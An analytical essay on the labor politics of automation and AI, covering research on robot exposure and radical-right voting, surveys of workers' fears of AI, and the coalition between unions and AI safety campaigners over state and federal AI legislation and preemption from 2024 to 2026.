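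Suppose men like the welder once had a 40% chance of a factory job with an automation score of 0.8, and a 60% chance of other work with a score of 0.2. His score, before counting any robots, is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.44. A neighbor with a 10% chance of factory work and a 90% chance of other work scores 0.26. The gap between their scores grows more when their country installs robots faster.

People at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers taught. That is a large difference, because average support for these parties in the sample was about 5%. It remained after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, fears about status and the effects of globalization. *We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier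 version of the study, predicted each country's robot adoption from adoption in other countries, so that a country's own politics could not easily explain both the robots and the votes. More exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

The study does not show that these voters turned against robots. Radical-right parties were campaigning mainly against immigration, and voting for them did nothing to limit factory automation. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig said he suspected that the decline of unions helped explain why the discontent moved rightward, but he was still collecting data to test the idea. If he is right, the politics of threatened programmers may depend partly on whether they have a union, and most do not.

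### Whom workers blame

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at MIT, ran three experiments to test whether voters blame immigrants and trade only because nobody has told them about automation. Zhang gave people evidence that automation threatened jobs much more than immigration or trade did, but their views on immigration and trade did not change, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reports that the information also did not increase support for policies that would prepare workers for future disruption.

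Zhang's results are compatible with the European ones. Anelli and colleagues measured how years of worse jobs affected people's votes, while Zhang measured how a few minutes' reading affected their views on policy. A man who loses a permanent contract because of a robot may become angry with the government and vote for the radical right without thinking about robots. Telling him about them would not improve his job or give him a different party to vote for.

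Wu (2021) offers a more specific explanation in *Misattributed blame*. Workers at risk from automation feel less secure in their jobs, but they often blame foreign trade and immigrants, so they demand policies that would do little to help them. Politicians have reasons to encourage this misplaced blame. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue that economic nationalists are united against imports but have mixed feelings about machines developed at home, which eliminate jobs but make the country more self-sufficient. A populist therefore gains more by attacking imports than automation. The same reasoning can apply to AI, because an American politician can present it as a national asset in a race with China.

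In another experiment, reported in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh surveyed a representative sample of the US workforce and told some people how likely workers in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation. This information did affect how much taxation and government support they wanted. Zhang asked about different policies, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. In Golin and Rauh's survey, people who feared automation more were also more likely to say they intended to join a union. But stated intentions are weak evidence of what people will do, and very few programmers have joined a union.

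Neither experiment shows whether threatened workers want to restrict the technology itself. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues asked about this directly in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022). Most people in their survey thought new technology at work was good, and few wanted to slow it down. Those who were worried about it did want to slow it down, but they were not noticeably more supportive of compensation for workers who lost out. Harry Bridges made the opposite choice for the West Coast dockworkers when he gave up resisting machines in return for money. An individual voter, unlike a union leader, has no one to negotiate compensation with, so asking the government to restrict the technology may seem simpler.

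### What workers expect from AI

AI worries a different group of workers. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, conducted in June and July 2026. Among white-collar workers, 40% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Jacobs works for the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. The Indian respondents were mostly educated office workers because the survey was online.

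Jacobs asked people what they valued about their work and sorted 6,224 of them into four groups. A third valued the work mainly for its own sake, because it gave them a sense of purpose or let them learn. Another 26% cared most about pay and benefits, 23% about the company of other people, and 17% about status. These shares hardly varied with income or between office and manual jobs.

People who expected AI to replace their own job were, on average, slightly less pessimistic than others about what it would do to their country's politics. Their expectations for their industry may help explain this surprising result. Among workers who thought AI would replace them, roughly half of those who worked for purpose, companionship or status thought it would increase the amount of work in their industry, compared with only 23% of those who worked mainly for pay.

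Pessimism rose sharply among people who expected AI to damage jobs across their whole industry. This fits Hirschman's argument about exit. A programmer who expects to be replaced can leave if they see plenty of other software jobs, but has nowhere obvious to go if they expect the whole industry to shrink. Hiring figures for an entire occupation may therefore predict its future politics better than layoffs at any one company.

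Jacobs also finds that pessimism rose more steeply among people who valued their work for more than the pay. Among workers who expected severe harm to jobs in their industry, those motivated by purpose were 0.98 standard deviations more pessimistic than the average respondent, and those motivated by pay were 0.84 more pessimistic. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average person and someone more pessimistic than five in six people. Jacobs suggests that welfare payments cannot replace the purpose or standing that a job provides. The difference is modest, though, and some of the link between the two kinds of pessimism probably arises because pessimistic people answer similar questions in similar ways. The survey also shows only a correlation, and people who already distrusted politicians may have been quicker to see AI as a threat.

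Jacobs has data on economic policy views only for Britain, where white-collar workers who thought AI would replace them leaned further left, toward redistribution. Manual and service workers there showed no clear pattern. Across the four countries combined, expecting to be replaced had no clear link with voting for right-wing or populist parties. So far, fear of AI does not seem to move voters toward these parties as robots did. This may be partly because many people who fear AI are graduates, who were already less likely to support those parties.

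Jacobs's results on guaranteed income are more useful for judging whether a buyout could work. About three-quarters of workers said they would quit for a guaranteed income equal to their current salary, and a slight majority would accept 80% of it. A fifth refused even 120%. People who thought AI was likely to replace them would accept less. These answers suggest that many threatened workers would settle, as New York's printers did in 1974, if someone could afford to pay them. But the offers were hypothetical, and nobody has proposed paying millions of office workers most of their salaries for life.

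Being pessimistic about AI's effect on politics is different from wanting to restrict it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries whether AI requires regulation and found strong support in every country. Support was higher among people who were older, better educated or richer, who knew more about AI, or who thought it was very risky. Neither political ideology nor occupation made a significant difference.

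Lundgren and Tallberg take the result on occupation to mean that worries about jobs are widespread rather than confined to particular groups. If they are right, threatened professionals are less likely to form a distinct bloc. But a general survey could miss a strong reaction in a small profession, because even a sample of 14,239 would include only a few mathematicians. Respondents can also agree that AI "requires regulation" without committing themselves to much.

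The same survey therefore had people choose between pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose safety-first proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals 44% of the time. But respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, who could best afford to fund a campaign against AI, favored safety less strongly than everyone else. This comparison was exploratory, and the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war rather than the testing of frontier models.

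Using AI may be part of the reason. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025) reports an experiment in which people who used generative AI came to see it more favorably and were less supportive of limiting it, according to a summary of the paper. They did not feel their own jobs were at greater risk, but they became more supportive of progressive social policy. If the effect lasts, an anti-AI constituency is less likely to form among programmers, most of whom use AI daily. It may not last, since the mathematician Terence Tao used AI for years before he turned against the companies that make it.

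### Which parties want to restrict AI

Workers who want to restrict AI need a party to vote for. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for speeches that mentioned AI or automation, then used a language model to identify the 5,317 that were about the effects on work. The model also recorded whether each speech treated AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response it proposed. In the main sample that a person also coded, the person and the model agreed 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work.

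Of the responses speakers mentioned, 55.2% were about investing in AI or helping people adopt it, 21.8% were about regulating or restricting it, and 20.6% were about training. Only 2.3% were about compensation, even though Chueri and Törnberg included unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and basic income in that category. They suggest that AI has not yet created a large enough group of identifiable losers to demand compensation. In earlier cases, buyouts came mostly from bargaining between unions and employers, so legislators are unlikely to propose them for threatened workers who have no union.

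Radical left parties are the most hostile to AI at work. About nine in ten of their speeches that took a clear view described it as a threat, and they usually favored regulating it. Greens also tended to see a threat but were evenly divided between regulating AI and promoting it. Social democrats, the traditional allies of organized labor, mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often and on balance favored adoption. Conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats mostly saw an opportunity.

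Although the radical right had gained votes from workers exposed to robots, its speakers talked about AI much as mainstream conservatives did, emphasizing competitiveness and national strength. One would expect this from Chaudoin and Mangini's argument. These parties could still change position if their own voters start losing jobs to AI.

Copyright and the protection of creative industries and the media was the largest topic among the proposals to regulate AI, at 36.1%. Safeguards against job losses came second, at 27.2%, and limits on algorithmic management and similar workplace protections made up 13%. Writers, actors and musicians had unions and a simple legal demand, and legislators apparently listened. But publishers and record companies wanted the same protection, so the outcome can't be credited to the unions alone.

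Parliamentary speeches are a poor guide to what governments will do, and well under 1% of them were about AI's effects on work. Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were friendlier to AI than opposition parties, even after accounting for ideology, so a party that criticizes AI in opposition may become less critical in office. But the public may want more intervention than politicians do. Chueri and Törnberg cite several surveys, including Heinrich and Witko (2025), that found support for slowing technological change or regulating its effects, but few parties outside the left have made either a priority.

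### The "Wired Belt" and the 2026 elections

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, predicts that threatened professionals will become a stronger political force than any the United States has seen in recent decades. His research group estimated the risk from AI for 784 occupations and mapped where the 9.3 million most vulnerable jobs are. *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt* (Angelo, 2026) reports that many of these jobs are in what Chakravorti calls the "Wired Belt," the suburbs of large cities, including those around Philadelphia, Atlanta, Phoenix and Detroit, where small shifts can decide a presidential election. Chakravorti expects these voters to be unusually effective because they write well and "know their congressman's phone number."

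Chakravorti is right that professionals have political skills that many laid-off factory workers lacked. His argument about geography is weaker. He says that one-sixth of the vulnerable jobs are in swing states, but the seven most closely contested states of 2024 have about 18% of the country's population, so the threatened jobs are not especially concentrated there. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, which found that 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI are mainly urban and already leaned left in 2024. Angry voters in those counties may have more influence over whom Democrats nominate than over which party wins.

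Many professionals have also made money from AI. An analysis by the bank Morgan Stanley, reported by Lichtenberg, found that the highest-earning fifth of Americans own shares worth about six times their yearly earnings from work. AI companies have driven much of the recent growth in share prices. Economists at Apollo, an investment firm, found that since 2023 real wages had grown 6.7 percentage points more slowly in the occupations that use AI most than in those that use it little. The effect was largest for the lowest-paid workers in those occupations and was not significant for the best-paid quarter.

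This explains well why professionals have not yet revolted, but it is weaker as a forecast. Households headed by people over 55 own 79% of the shares, so the young workers whose hiring has slowed most have the least protection. A 30-year-old lawyer with student debt may own very little. Morgan Stanley's figures also describe a small fall in earnings, which is much easier to offset than the loss of a whole salary.

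Uncertainty may also hold professionals back. Chakravorti thinks the threat alone should push people to act. The workers interviewed in The New Republic's *For White-Collar Workers, AI Also Stands for "Apocalyptic Insecurity"* are frightened, but one still builds AI systems for an insurance technology company even though she suspects they will eventually replace her. The article describes the danger as "too ill defined for people to act on," although it also expresses hope that office and manual workers will unite, as they did in the 1930s. Yorkshire's croppers could count the shearing frames, but an office worker who can't tell whether her job will disappear in one year or fifteen has a harder time deciding what to demand.

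In the 2026 midterm campaign, candidates responded to anger about AI, but mostly to anger about data centers. By August, Lichtenberg reports, Democrats in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania were running advertisements against data centers, and Republicans were quietly distancing themselves from policies many of them had championed. Two of those states contain "Wired Belt" suburbs, around Detroit and Philadelphia. But an advertisement against a data center can appeal to anyone who pays an electricity bill, so these campaigns are weak evidence of a revolt by threatened professionals. A better test of the Tufts prediction would compare suburbs with similar incomes, education and past results but different exposure to AI, and see whether midterm votes shifted more in the more exposed ones.

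Opposition to data centers is much clearer. A Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their area. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of the year, matching the total for all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures that Lichtenberg cites. In July New York became the first state to adopt a moratorium on large data centers.

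These opponents turned a dislike of AI's effects into binding restrictions, which few threatened professionals have done. But their reasons seem to have had little to do with jobs. In a July Politico poll, nearly 60% of Americans said that data centers raise electricity bills, up from 43% in January, and about 60% said that the projects cost more than they give back. Residents near a proposed site are a small group facing a large and visible burden, which in Olson's terms makes them easy to organize, and they can press local officials to reject the building. Programmers live all over the country, and an employer can replace them with a model running in any town that approved a data center. The two groups could campaign together against a particular data center, but a company could satisfy the residents by paying for its own power and water, without making the programmers' jobs any safer.

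## Unions and AI safety campaigners: what they have won together and where they part

AI safety campaigners and unions have worked on some of the same laws. The campaigners have technical expertise but few members, while the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, represents nearly 15 million workers. Since 2024, campaigners and unions have helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, but they have found it much harder to pass new laws together.

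### What each side asks for

Unions mostly want a say in what happens after an employer starts using AI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* reports that they prioritize contract terms against mass layoffs and overly broad use of the technology. In May 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to the unions, led a letter asking Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI legislation. The signers included the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the Communications Workers of America, according to the institute's *40 Organizations* (2026).

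Safety campaigners are more concerned with the companies that build the most capable models. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to Senate leaders to ask for safety standards set and enforced by the government, mandatory independent evaluations of advanced models, and freedom for states to go further. They called this the minimum they would expect from a federal law.

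| Issue | Workplace AI rules | Frontier AI safety rules | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any employer that uses AI on or in place of workers | The few developers of the most capable models | Little |
| Disclosure | Notice to workers about AI that affects their jobs | Published safety plans and reports of dangerous incidents | Little |
| Checks | A human decision before discipline or dismissal | Independent testing before release | Little |
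| Power to refuse | Limits on replacing workers | Government power to block a model | None |
| Money | Training and income for displaced workers | Fines for developers that break the rules | Little |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for workers who report harm | Protection for AI staff who report catastrophic risks | Strong |
| Liability | No special immunity for AI companies | Developers pay for damage their models do | Strong |
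| State laws | No preemption | No preemption of stronger state laws | Strong |

Even the strong overlaps have limits. California's frontier safety law, SB 53, protects whistleblowers whose job is to manage catastrophic risks at AI companies, so a nurse who reports that her hospital's software keeps missing infections has to rely on other laws. The AFL-CIO has criticized politicians who want to shield AI companies from lawsuits and oversight, and safety campaigners agree. But a clerk whose employer replaces her with a model that works as intended would probably have nobody to sue under either side's proposals.

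The two kinds of rules also apply to different companies. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Suppose an insurer replaces 500 claims clerks with a model that took 10^24 operations to train, from a developer that makes nothing larger. The bill would not help the clerks, because the model is a hundred times too small to be covered. Workplace rules would give a regulator no reason to intervene if a laboratory tested a dangerous model in private without replacing anyone.

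No union signed the September letter to the Senate. Common Cause and Public Citizen, which campaign on democracy and consumer protection, did sign it, and they have also joined unions in opposing preemption.

### California and New York, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to assess their risks, adopt safeguards and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Leicht writes in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that safety campaigners had sought the union's help because actors were an influential group with a stake in slowing AI.

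Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite the actors' support. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He had just signed two bills on digital replicas, which mattered far more to actors' incomes. Those bills gave the union what it most wanted, so he could reject its second request with little political risk.

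A weaker bill became law the next year. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not let the state block a model. The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security Project Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, and Anthropic endorsed it. In New York, Encode also campaigned for the RAISE Act, which Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

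Newsom changed his position more because of the bill's contents than because of union pressure. An expert group he convened after the 2024 veto recommended transparency, and SB 53 followed much of its advice. One of the leading developers also found the bill acceptable. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE protects anyone's job from AI, so most unions had little reason to prioritize either.

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act," which the AFL-CIO had backed. *Major federation of unions calls for 'worker-centered AI' future* reports that SB 7 would have required humans to oversee dismissals and discipline involving AI. Newsom considered the bill's notice requirements too broad. An AFL-CIO official called the veto a disappointment but not a deterrent.

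The unions did less well than the safety campaigners, even though they have far more members in California. SB 53 placed duties on a handful of AI developers, while SB 7 would have affected employers throughout the economy, many of which had no other interest in AI policy. Business groups could present SB 7 as a burden on ordinary companies. This suggests that adding workplace rules to a frontier safety bill would bring in new opponents as well as new supporters.

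Unions increased the pressure on Newsom in 2026. The California Labor Federation launched what the Maritime Trades Department's *Federation* calls its most ambitious AI agenda to date, and held a summit on AI as part of a national AFL-CIO campaign. At the press conference that followed, a speaker warned that workers across the country were watching. In June, Massachusetts AFL-CIO president Chrissy Lynch dismissed Newsom's recent executive order on AI because it led only to more research, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Newsom has more reason to care what union leaders in other states think because he may run for president.

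### The fight over preemption

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The AFL-CIO and about 30 national labor organizations asked senators to remove the ban. (The Transportation Trades Department's *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws* counted 29 besides the federation, while the AFL-CIO counted 32.) Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then offered to shorten the ban to five years. In a letter of June 30, the AFL-CIO (2025) called this compromise even worse than the original and urged senators to delete the ban. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

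That margin makes the fight look easier than it was. The day before the vote, Republican leaders still hoped to pass the five-year version. The margin also makes it hard to say how much the unions contributed. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child safety groups all opposed the ban, and several of them had more influence over Republican senators than unions did.

The ban's supporters tried again that autumn to pass it, this time in the annual defense bill. In November the AFL-CIO (2025) asked House members to reject any such provision, and Congress left it out. In December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law, though it cannot override one as an act of Congress can, so state AI laws remained under threat despite the unions' victory in Congress.

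In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 130 organizations, including the service workers' union SEIU, asked Congress to reject it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. Its defenders wanted to prevent the 50 states from passing conflicting laws. Opponents replied that states had passed very few laws on the subject and had deliberately made them compatible.

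The opponents exaggerated the draft's reach. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the draft preempted state rules on developing models but left states free to regulate how people use them. Demand Progress, the advocacy group that organized the letter, described it as a ban on state regulation of AI. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the preemption further, to three functions. Representative Scott Peters, another supporter, said in a statement published by Obernolte's office that researchers and civil society groups had helped improve the bill.

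The distinction between developing and using AI could divide the coalition. A federal law that preempted only state rules on development might override much of SB 53 and RAISE while leaving California free to pass SB 7 again. Safety campaigners would lose state laws they had worked for, while unions would lose almost nothing. Unions have opposed preemption partly because the first proposals also threatened the laws they wanted. We don't yet know how hard they would fight a version that spared those laws.

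By December 2026, the three main federal proposals on frontier AI all left stronger state laws alone. Eighteen months earlier, the leading proposal had been a ten-year ban on state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. The coalition of unions and AI safety campaigners deserves some of the credit, but a series of AI safety incidents in the summer of 2026 had also made it harder for politicians to argue for less regulation.

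### The teachers' union and the federal bills

The clearest sign that a large union might support frontier safety rules came from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). It has 1.875 million members, about an eighth of the AFL-CIO's total, and represents nurses and public employees as well as teachers. In September its president, Randi Weingarten, spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington and published a column, the AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026). She wrote that warnings about rogue AI extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction" (VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*).

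On December 1, *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (Weingarten, 2026) called for an immediate pause in developing and deploying frontier systems that could cause a catastrophe, until enforceable, independently verified safeguards were in place. Weingarten also wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities without meaningful human control. These demands go further than the September letter to the Senate, which did not call for a pause.

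Weingarten mentions workers' economic security, but her main argument is about catastrophe and who should control AI, which makes her statement hard to dismiss as job protection. It is still a statement by one union president. We will know more about the union's commitment if it spends money on the issue or refuses to endorse an otherwise friendly candidate over it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already proposed something stricter, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill defines this as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could bring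 up to 20 years in prison. Staff at AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, but Cappelletti gave it little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

The three more moderate proposals would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when unintended actions by their models harmed other people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the draft as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent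 evaluators and sets no binding federal standards.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Weingarten wants. It would let the government limit how quickly a model's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow the government to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act's measures would start only 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029. But the government could issue emergency orders much sooner. All three bills satisfy the AFL-CIO's demand that Congress leave stronger state laws alone.

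That agreement does not mean unions support the bills. The bills concern the safety of models, and a union might accept every safety term but still want something for its members before lobbying for the bills. In a resolution passed at its June convention, the AFL-CIO told politicians to choose between "Big Tech's drive to maximize profits" and working people. Axios reported that speakers there complained mostly about surveillance of workers, digital replicas and discriminatory algorithms. None of the three bills is mainly about those problems.

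### Why organized labor has not led the opposition

Some unions profit from AI because data centers need electricians, plumbers and carpenters. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026. Without data centers, private nonresidential construction in June would have been nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. A local branch of the electrical workers' union in the Washington area has taken on hundreds of apprentices. These workers are much like the projectionists who gained from sound film while cinema musicians lost their jobs.

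Construction unions have made formal agreements with AI companies. In March 2026 North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. A month later it announced a labor agreement for a data center campus in Michigan. Unions in the coalition have also lobbied against state moratoriums on data centers, which puts them in conflict with the residents who have done most to restrict AI companies so far.

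The AFL-CIO's leaders cannot easily side with the residents without offending these members. Lynch and others at its convention opposed the data center moratorium that Sanders supports. Weingarten also opposes a national moratorium, despite appearing at the event where Sanders presented the idea. In September Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, argued publicly that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible. Turner's union represents office workers, so the disagreement is between people who build data centers and people whom the models inside them might replace.

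The AFT has its own ties to the industry. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are partners in its academy for training teachers to use AI, and they initially promised it $23 million. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) argues that the union's safety standard for schools is compromised because the union signed it with a company that funds the academy. The site is hostile to union leaders in general, but the conflict of interest is real, because a union that depends on a company's money may hesitate to offend it.

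Weingarten's later call for a pause counts against the harshest version of this criticism, because a pause would stop some of the partners' most important work. The money is also small for a union of this size, about $12 per member. Weingarten says the union will keep working with companies that accept binding safeguards. The union has some leverage over companies in schools, where teachers can resist a product they distrust, but much less over what a lab does with a model it never sells to schools.

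Union members also have savings invested in companies that benefit from AI. In September the American Federation of Teachers' *AFT Demands Financial Regulators Investigate AI Bubble Risks to Workers' Retirement Security* (2026) asked the Treasury to examine the danger to members' pensions if AI companies could not repay their debts. An immediate pause in AI development could cause the fall in share prices that the union fears. It might still hurt pensions less than a larger crash later, but a pension trustee and a safety campaigner could reasonably disagree about when to pause.

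### What an alliance could do to safety laws

In early 2025, Leicht expected job losses to dominate AI politics. Voters notice unemployment and care a great deal about it, and for generations they have heard politicians promise jobs. Catastrophic risk is less tangible, and Leicht feared that legislators would neglect any policy without an obvious connection to work. Safety campaigners could ally with threatened workers, ally with the technology companies that threaten them, or stay out of the conflict.

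An alliance with workers could bring safety campaigners more votes. The preemption fights are the best evidence for this, because unions gave opponents of preemption a constituency in every state. Safety campaigners are also learning to threaten politicians directly. In October 2026, Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Such a threat is more believable from an organization with millions of members.

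Votes have been less useful for passing laws, since Newsom vetoed both SB 1047 and SB 7 despite union support. An alliance could also reduce safety campaigners' access to the Trump administration. Leicht warned that Trump's technology advisers would be less willing to listen to people they associated with efforts to protect jobs. That access still matters because the administration already has an informal system for approving advanced models, according to Hashim and colleagues. But by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were asking for more oversight than Trump wanted, so the conflict is no longer simply between workers and technology companies.

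Unions could also try to turn a safety bill into job protection, as the rail unions did with crew-size laws. The SAFE AI Act would allow the government to require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" over AI development. A legislator could extend that phrase to hospitals or insurance offices, where it might require a person to approve every decision. Human approval would catch dangerous mistakes in some of those places and mainly preserve jobs in others.

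Adding workplace rules to an AI safety law could weaken it even if every added rule were sensible. Suppose a regulator has 100 evaluators and oversees ten developers, so it can assign ten people to each. If Congress also asks it to inspect AI in 10,000 workplaces and half the staff take on that work, each developer has only five evaluators and each inspector has 200 workplaces. Employers that never objected to the original law would also have a reason to oppose it. Congress could avoid the staffing problem by giving the workplace rules to the Labor Department, but employers would still have a reason to object.

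Some safety campaigners might accept these drawbacks because workplace limits would reduce AI companies' revenue and so slow their research. This is an indirect way to reduce catastrophic risk, and a company could still use its most dangerous models internally to do AI research, where nurses and insurance clerks have no jobs to protect. Restricting how customers use AI might even encourage the company to keep more of its best models for internal use.

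Third, unions might accept compensation and give up safety terms in return. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax large technology companies to pay for training, national service jobs and better unemployment benefits. *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026) includes endorsements from Weingarten and Sean O'Brien, the president of the Teamsters. The bill resembles the musicians' levy more than a dockworkers' buyout, since it would fund general programs rather than guarantee particular workers' incomes.

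Such a fund could make unions less willing to support a pause. If it received 1% of AI companies' revenue, for example, a pause that reduced their revenue by $100 billion would cost the fund $1 billion. Congress could also combine compensation with preemption of state safety laws, so that unions could oppose preemption only by opposing the compensation too. The West Coast dockworkers gave up their work rules for much less per member than many office workers would want, and few people outside the union had any say in the deal.

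Unions have not clearly made this trade over AI. Weingarten endorsed Kelly's bill in September and called for a pause in December, so a union leader can want both. But the trade would become more tempting if many members lost their jobs at once, because unemployed workers need money immediately, while it is uncertain when they would need safer models. Unions would find it even easier to accept a partial preemption law that spared workplace rules, because they would keep everything they had won.

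### The argument for a broader movement

Mills Rodrigo argues that unions are missing an opportunity. Local opposition to data centers is widespread, and voters rejected many of these projects in the midterm elections, but labor leaders have not turned this opposition into a larger campaign against AI. Safety campaigners could also argue for joining forces with anyone who wants to slow AI, because they are few and a pause or a licensing law would hurt some of the richest companies in the world.

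Unions whose members build data centers have a strong reply to opponents of construction. Don Slaiman, political coordinator of the electrical workers' branch near Washington, wrote in August that people who enjoy online banking and streaming films should accept the buildings that make them possible. A movement defined by opposition to data centers would lose these workers, including any who would support testing dangerous models. Campaigners can support safety laws without opposing data centers, so they might keep more allies by leaving construction out of their demands.

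A broad movement also has to accept allies that some of its members dislike. The Pro-Human Assembly put Weingarten on a platform with Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and the World Socialist Web Site attacked her for it. Bannon can reach Republicans who would ignore a teachers' union, but the association may drive away some of the union's own members. Neither Bannon's followers nor the AFT's members have agreed on what should happen after a pause.

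The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised a different objection to Leicht's analysis in 2025. He noted that AI was already automating some software development without much opposition, and thought disputes over jobs mattered little compared with the arrival of AI more capable than humans. Leicht replied that coding tools had not yet displaced many programmers, and that politics would determine which safety policies were possible no matter how powerful AI became. Mowshowitz was right about programmers' initial reaction, but Leicht's second point is harder to dismiss, because even a government convinced that AI is dangerous needs enough support to pass a law.

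Leicht's prediction that jobs would crowd out safety has not yet come true. In late 2026 Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, and supporters of the SAFE AI Act cited dangerous incidents and expert warnings, not unemployment. But Leicht was predicting what would happen once displacement became large and visible, which the employment data do not yet show. If displacement does reach that point, safety campaigners will have less control over the debate.

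Staying out of labor politics would not necessarily protect safety groups. Leicht notes that they are separate organizations, so opponents can blame all of them for an alliance that only one has made. A limited agreement with unions may carry less risk than a full merger or complete separation. The most useful promise unions and safety groups could make each other is to oppose preemption of either workplace or frontier safety laws, since Congress could most easily divide them by preserving one kind and preempting the other.
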